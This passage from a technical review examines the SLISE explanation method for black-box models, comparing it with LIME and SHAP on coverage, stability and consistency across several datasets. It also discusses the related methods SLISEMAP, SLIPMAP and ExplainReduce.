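It is also unclear how much the choice matters to users. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight Shapley variants in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. None of the variants made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made the participants more confident. The study did not include SLISE, so we don't know whether SLISE's explanations would help more.

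Behaviour off the data manifold matters most when a model may receive unfamiliar inputs. SLISE can explain predictions on a new kind of data once someone has collected enough of it, but it cannot show how the model would behave on inputs that nobody has recorded. A developer testing for failures on such inputs needs artificial data.

### Choosing the data

SLISE's explanation depends on the dataset, so users can choose what an item is compared with by changing the data. Björklund and colleagues repeated their analysis of the handwritten 2 with only 2s and 3s in the dataset. The left side of the image became less important, because both digits have few dark pixels there. The centre and right side became more important, because 3s have more dark pixels there. The new explanation shows what distinguishes this 2 from 3s, while the original shows what distinguishes it from all other digits.

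This is useful, but other methods can do something similar. One variant in the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues takes its replacement values only from items with chosen model outputs. Two people who choose different data can also get different SLISE explanations of the same prediction from the same model, so a user needs to know which data an explanation is based on.

The researchers checked their explanation of the digit with an artificial input, a horizontal line that the network scored as 66.3% likely to be a 2. This score is weak support for the explanation if the network's outputs are unreliable off the data manifold. It seems more reasonable here to treat the score as informative, and so to accept that artificial inputs can be useful, because the researchers used the line to test a specific prediction and not to build the explanation.

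The particle-jet example shows how much an explanation can change with the model and settings. In both 2019 and 2023, the researchers explained why a neural network classified the same jet as coming from a quark rather than a gluon. According to theory, gluon jets tend to be wider and contain more particles, while in quark jets a few particles carry most of the energy. The table lists the variables that both explanations used, with the terms from 2023.

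| Variable | What it describes | Coefficient, 2019 | Coefficient, 2023 | Term, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QG_ptD | How the energy is distributed | 0.18 | 0.061 | 0.256 |
| jetGirth | Width | −0.05 | −0.604 | 0.730 |
| QG_axis2 | Width | −0.02 | −0.529 | 0.546 |
| jetPt | Transverse momentum | 0.01 | 0.054 | 0.359 |
| QG_mult | Number of particles | 0 | −0.437 | 0.118 |

The two papers scaled the data differently, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The energy distribution had by far the largest coefficient in the 2019 paper, while the two measures of width had the largest coefficients and terms in the 2023 paper. Björklund and colleagues had trained a different network, added two variables and changed the settings by 2023, so the results do not contradict each other.

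Both explanations were judged to be consistent with physical theory. This is only weak evidence that either one describes its network correctly. Theory links both width and energy distribution to the type of jet, so an explanation could be based on the wrong property and still be consistent with theory.

### Locality without a distance

SLISE uses no distance measure, so the subset it selects can include items far from the one being explained, and the explanation can be wrong about how the model behaves near that item.

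Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input, x, goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2, and repeats this zigzag up to x = 10. The data are spread evenly, and the item to explain is at x = 0.5, where the model's slope is 1. With ε = 0.1, a line with that slope fits about 10% of the data, nearly all of it between 0 and 1. A nearly flat line through the same point fits about 20%, because it crosses the zigzag ten times. SLISE would choose the nearly flat line, which suggests that x hardly matters. With ε = 0.02, the nearly flat line fits only about 4%, while the line with slope 1 still fits about 10%, so SLISE would choose the correct local slope.

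The user has no simple way to know how small the tolerance must be. Checking how far the items in the subset are from the explained item would help, at least for data where distance has a clear meaning.

*MASALA* (Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) also fits a linear surrogate to real data, but it requires items to have similar feature values as well as similar model behaviour. It divides each feature's range into regions where the model's predictions follow a roughly linear trend, then uses only the items that fall in the same region as the explained item for every feature. On the zigzag, this should exclude the distant crossings. However, few items may qualify when there are many features, and the method still needs a distance threshold to find the regions.

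Björklund and colleagues suggest adding distance-based weights to SLISE in future work. Users with a sensible distance measure can already try this through the item weights in the R package.

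## Does SLISE explain better than LIME and SHAP?

A SLISE surrogate matches the black-box model on more real items than a LIME or SHAP surrogate does. This was the clearest result of Björklund and colleagues' 2023 numerical comparison, and it held on all five datasets. On the other measures, SLISE's lead was smaller or absent, and sometimes SLISE did worse.

Four of the datasets are the cars, particle jets, film reviews and handwritten digits described earlier. The fifth consists of jet images, in which each pixel records the energy that passed through one part of a particle detector. The researchers ran every method 100 times on each dataset. They used LIME with and without sorting the variables into bins, and tried two sizes of super-pixel on images. They used Sampling SHAP on every dataset, and also used Kernel SHAP on images, with grey as the background value. They gave LIME and SHAP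 10,000 altered copies per explanation, more than usual. For SLISE, they tuned λ by cross-validation and chose the ε that gave a subset closest in size to half the dataset.

Of the two baselines, the global one uses a single linear model, fitted to the whole dataset, for every item, and the random one uses randomly drawn coefficients. On images, the researchers also tested a hybrid, LIME-SLISE, which uses LIME's smaller super-pixels and altered images but fits the surrogate with SLISE.

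They used five measures:

- Local accuracy is the surrogate's error on the explained item (lower is better).
- Coverage is the share of all items on which the surrogate's prediction is within 0.1 of the black-box model's.
- Relevance is how much the black-box model's output changes when someone alters the features that the explanation ranks highest.
- Consistency is how similarly two runs on the same item rank the features.
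- Stability is the surrogate's error on the explained item's nearest neighbour (lower is better).

### Local accuracy and coverage

SLISE and SHAP both have a local error of exactly 0 because both force the surrogate through the explained item. Local error therefore can't show which of the two is better, but it does reveal a weakness in LIME. On the car data, LIME's average error was 0.227 with bins and 0.296 without, both higher than the global model's 0.194. A LIME explanation could therefore be further from the prediction it explains than a model that isn't fitted to the individual car.

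The table shows coverage, with the best variant of SHAP and LIME on each dataset.

| Dataset | SLISE | SHAP | LIME | Global model | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.347 | 0.166 | 0.336 | 0.344 | 0.031 |
| Particle jets | 0.743 | 0.274 | 0.411 | 0.739 | 0.161 |
| Film reviews | 0.325 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.282 | 0.194 |
| Digits | 0.700 | 0.320 | 0.160 | 0.379 | 0.247 |
| Jet images | 0.399 | 0.276 | 0.262 | 0.245 | 0.252 |

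SLISE has the highest coverage everywhere, but it optimises nearly the same quantity, with a tolerance of ε instead of 0.1. SHAP's surrogate describes the effect of keeping or replacing the explained item's own values, so there is little reason to expect it to predict other items, as coverage requires. On the film reviews and jet images, SHAP and LIME barely beat random coefficients, and on the digits even the better LIME variant did worse than random. This suggests that coverage is a poor test of what SHAP and LIME are meant to do.

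The global model is a fairer comparison. On the cars and the particle jets, it covers almost as many items as SLISE. There are only 32 cars, so the gap between 0.344 and 0.347 is about a tenth of one car. The neural network for the particle jets seems to behave much like a single logistic regression on most jets, and SLISE mainly adds an exact match on the explained jet. On the digits and jet images, one global model covers far fewer items than SLISE, so local explanations are more useful on these datasets.

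The hybrid partly shows where the advantage on images comes from. On the digits, LIME with small super-pixels covers 0.160 of the items. Fitting the surrogate with SLISE instead raises this to 0.265, and using real images and single pixels raises it to 0.700. Most of the gain therefore comes from the last step, but the hybrid cannot separate the effects of real images and single pixels.

Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki (2022), in *SLISEMAP*, ran a similar comparison on four other datasets: house prices, air quality, spam and simulated particle collisions. SLISE covered between 35% and 57% of the items, SHAP between 8% and 24%, and LIME between 9% and 27%. They set the coverage threshold so that a global model would cover 30%. SLISE used the same threshold as its error tolerance, so it was optimising almost exactly what they measured.

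In that comparison, SLISE took 768 seconds to explain all 1,000 air-quality items, or about 0.8 seconds each. SHAP took 446 seconds, and LIME took 3,786 seconds with bins and 80 without. SLISE was faster than SHAP on the house-price and spam data, and slightly slower on the particle-collision data.

### Relevance and stability

To measure relevance, the researchers inverted the highest-ranked pixels in images and moved the highest-ranked variables in tables by one standard deviation. The paper plots the results without giving numbers. SLISE did about as well as the other methods, a reasonable result on a test that relies on artificial inputs. For explanations that use bins, the researchers tried moving each variable in both directions and kept the better one. For SLISE, they tried only the direction given by the sign of its coefficient.

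SLISE stood out only on the jet images, where it was the one method that consistently found the right pixels. Grey is a poor replacement value there because it stands for energy, so turning an empty pixel grey amounts to adding particles to the jet. The researchers considered using the background colour instead but rejected it because empty space can matter to the classification. Their result is good evidence that a default replacement value can fail badly, but weaker evidence against a version of SHAP adapted to jets.

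SLISE had the lowest stability error on four datasets. On the film reviews, the global model's error was slightly lower (0.198, against 0.204 for SLISE and 0.205 for SHAP). Some of SLISE's leads are small compared with the variation between runs. On the digits, its error was 0.049, against 0.055 for SHAP with grey pixels, and if the ± figures in the paper are standard deviations, each of these averages is uncertain by about 0.01. SLISE's lead is clear on the particle jets, where its error was 0.037, against 0.065 for SHAP.

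### Consistency

Two runs of the same method on the same item can give different explanations, because LIME and SHAP draw random copies and SLISE can start its search from random candidates. Amparore (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, proposed checking for this by repeating the explanation and comparing the sets of features. Björklund and colleagues instead compared the rankings of the coefficients, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For this test they returned LIME and SHAP to their default numbers of copies. The table again gives the best variant of each.

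| Dataset | SLISE | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.816 | 0.949 | 0.961 |
| Particle jets | 0.999 | 0.954 | 0.990 |
| Film reviews | 0.875 | 0.981 | 0.946 |
| Digits | 0.664 | 0.414 | 0.962 |
| Jet images | 0.997 | 0.691 | 0.974 |

SLISE was almost perfectly consistent on both jet datasets. On the cars and the film reviews, it was the least consistent method apart from the random baseline. In the text, the researchers acknowledge problems with the cars and the digits but do not mention the film reviews. They attribute the problems to having few items relative to the number of features, which gives the loss more local minima.

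If no coefficients are tied, a value of 0.664 means that two runs put about 83% of pixel pairs in the same order. LIME's 0.962 on the digits is not quite comparable, because all pixels in a super-pixel share one coefficient, which produces many ties. With smaller super-pixels, LIME's consistency fell to 0.758. SHAP with grey pixels reached only 0.101, though more copies would probably raise this.

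High consistency alone does not make an explanation good. The global model scores a perfect 1 on every dataset because it gives the same explanation for every item. Low consistency is still a practical problem for SLISE, because someone who explains the same film review twice may see the words listed in a different order.

### What the comparison left out

The 2023 comparison did not involve users. Instead, a physicist who co-authored the paper judged whether the jet explanations agreed with theory. The comparison also left out conditional Shapley values. Both SHAP variants tested ignore dependence between features, so the results cannot show whether SLISE has any advantage over a version of SHAP that stays close to the data manifold.

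The black-box models were small by current standards. The largest were neural networks for low-resolution images, and the text model was a support vector machine using the 1,000 most common words. SLISE works on raw digit images because the digits are all centred and scaled the same way. Björklund and colleagues expect more complex images to require more data or different features.

They tried one such alternative by applying SLISE to the activations of neurons inside the digit network. For each neuron, they generated an image that activates it strongly, to show users what it responds to. In their explanation of a 3, the neuron with a large weight responded to empty space between the centre and the top of the image, with dark pixels above and below. Another of the six neurons shown had no obvious connection to 3s. This approach might extend to larger networks, but it loses two of SLISE's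 advantages because it requires access to the network's internals and relies on artificial images.

No independent group appears to have published a comparison of SLISE with LIME or SHAP. The closest independent evidence comes from Alkhonini and Fkih (2026), who tested five explanation methods, not including SLISE, on data with known correct explanations. Correlation between features affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of method did. When correlation was high, MAPLE, which fits weighted linear models to real training items, outperformed the methods based on Shapley values. This is mildly encouraging for SLISE, which also relies on real items, but MAPLE selects and weights them differently.

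An independent test of SLISE would also have to choose which points to score the surrogates on. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) compared LIME with SLIME, which replaces the linear surrogate with a formula found by searching over many mathematical expressions. They trained neural networks on eight tabular datasets and explained five items from each. They scored both surrogates on 500 new artificial points, drawn from a normal distribution around the item with a spread estimated from its nearest real neighbours.

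SLIME did much better on most measures. On Californian house prices, its median R² over the five items was −0.07, while LIME's was −31.6. An R² of 1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average. SLIME did better partly because it can fit curves. But Tan and colleagues also fitted SLIME to 500 artificial points from the same distribution as the test points, along with some real neighbours, whereas LIME used its default settings and drew its copies from a wider region.

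SLISE was not in this test and would have been at a disadvantage, because it never uses artificial points and its subset may lie far from the explained item. Measuring coverage on real items favours SLISE. A fair comparison would report errors on both held-out real items and artificial neighbours, so users can decide which matter to them.

### One prediction can have several explanations

When two runs of SLISE disagree, one may have ended in a poor local minimum, or both explanations may be equally good. Suppose a model outputs the largest of three inputs, and the item to explain has the values 2, 2 and 0. The surrogate "output = first input" is exactly right for this item and for every item whose first input is the largest. The surrogate "output = second input" is just as good, but SLISE reports only one of them.

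Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki used this model to introduce SLISEMAP, which finds a local surrogate for every item at once and draws a map of them. Items with similar surrogates end up close together on the map, even if their features differ. SLISEMAP gives each item i a position on a plane and a surrogate of its own. If D(i, j) is the distance between items i and j on the map, item j has the weight

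W(i, j) = exp(−D(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(−D(i, k))

in the fit of item i's surrogate. An item three units away therefore counts about 5% as much as item i itself. SLISEMAP adjusts the positions and the surrogates together to minimise

Σᵢ Σⱼ W(i, j) L(i, j) + a lasso penalty

where L(i, j) is the error of item i's surrogate on item j. The error falls when items move towards others whose surrogates also fit them. To avoid poor local minima, the algorithm sometimes moves an item straight to the neighbourhood whose surrogates fit it best.

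The user sets the overall radius of the map. If the radius is very small, all items share one global surrogate. If it is very large, each surrogate fits only its own item. The researchers recommend 3.5, which worked well on all their datasets.

One test of SLISEMAP used 99 items, each with four random features and an output equal to the largest of the first three. SLISEMAP produced three clusters, one for each feature that can be the largest, and ignored the fourth feature. On the house-price data, surrogates from only one part of the map fitted some items well, while surrogates from several parts fitted other items about equally well. Unlike a single SLISE explanation, the map shows this ambiguity.

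The trade-off is that SLISEMAP, unlike SLISE, does not require a surrogate to pass through the item it explains, and its surrogates covered fewer items than SLISE's on all four datasets in the 2022 comparison. It also evaluates every surrogate on every item, so doubling the data quadruples the computation. On most datasets, a few hundred items were enough to build a good map, and users can add the rest later.

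Ambiguity also occurs in scientific data. In *Using Slisemap to interpret physical data*, Seppäläinen, Björklund and colleagues (2023) applied the method to particle jets and two collections of molecules. They drew pairs of samples that shared half their items and checked whether the shared items kept the same neighbours on the map. The jets kept their neighbours reasonably well and the molecules less well, but the overall set of surrogates was stable in all three datasets. A chemist can therefore trust the main patterns on the map more than the explanation of a single molecule.

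SLIPMAP, a later variant of SLISEMAP, uses a fixed number of surrogates, usually far fewer than the number of items, and assigns each item to one of them. With 10,000 items and 100 surrogates, it compares 1 million pairs instead of SLISEMAP's 100 million.

### Reducing many explanations to a few

If many items share nearly the same surrogate, a few surrogates may be enough to describe the whole black-box model. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) presents a way to choose them. The method starts with a large set of local explanations from any method whose surrogates can make predictions. It then selects k of them so that as many items as possible have at least one selected surrogate within an error tolerance. Coverage in the 2023 comparison instead scores each surrogate separately.

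Finding the best selection is NP-hard, so ExplainReduce uses a greedy algorithm. It first picks the surrogate that covers the most items, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining items. Suppose there are six items, and surrogate A covers items 1 to 3, B covers 4 to 6, and C covers 2 to 5. With k = 2, the greedy algorithm picks C first and covers only five items, whereas A and B together cover all six.

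The greedy algorithm always covers at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ times as many items as the best possible selection. This is 75% for k = 2 and 67% for k = 5, and it never falls below about 63%. The guarantee applies only to selections from the explanations supplied, so a poor starting set can still give a poor result. Seppäläinen and colleagues computed the exact optimum for 100 LIME explanations and k = 5 on four datasets, and the greedy algorithm reached 97% to 99% of the optimal coverage, well above the guaranteed 67%.

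Of two other versions, one minimises the average error and the other balances error against coverage. The error-minimising version was further from the optimum on the training data, with about twice the optimal error on one dataset. On test data, the ratio to the optimal error averaged no more than about 1.2.

The researchers tested ExplainReduce on twelve datasets with explanations from several methods, including LIME, SHAP and SLISEMAP but not SLISE. On many of the datasets, five surrogates predicted the black-box model's output on new items about as well as the full set of 500 explanations, and sometimes better. Four surrogates chosen from 500 SLISEMAP explanations of particle jets agreed with physical theory. ExplainReduce took seconds, while two rival methods took hundreds or thousands of seconds.

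A small set of local surrogates is not always better than one global model. On census data used to predict income, a single linear model had a lower error on new items than even the full sets of local linear explanations, although it fitted only about 60% of items within the tolerance. One likely reason is that ExplainReduce gives each new item the surrogate of the nearest training item, and a poor distance measure can lead to the wrong surrogate.

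ExplainReduce also assigns only one surrogate to each item, even when several fit. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest keeping all the surrogates that fit an item and using them to calculate confidence intervals for its explanation, but they leave this to future work.
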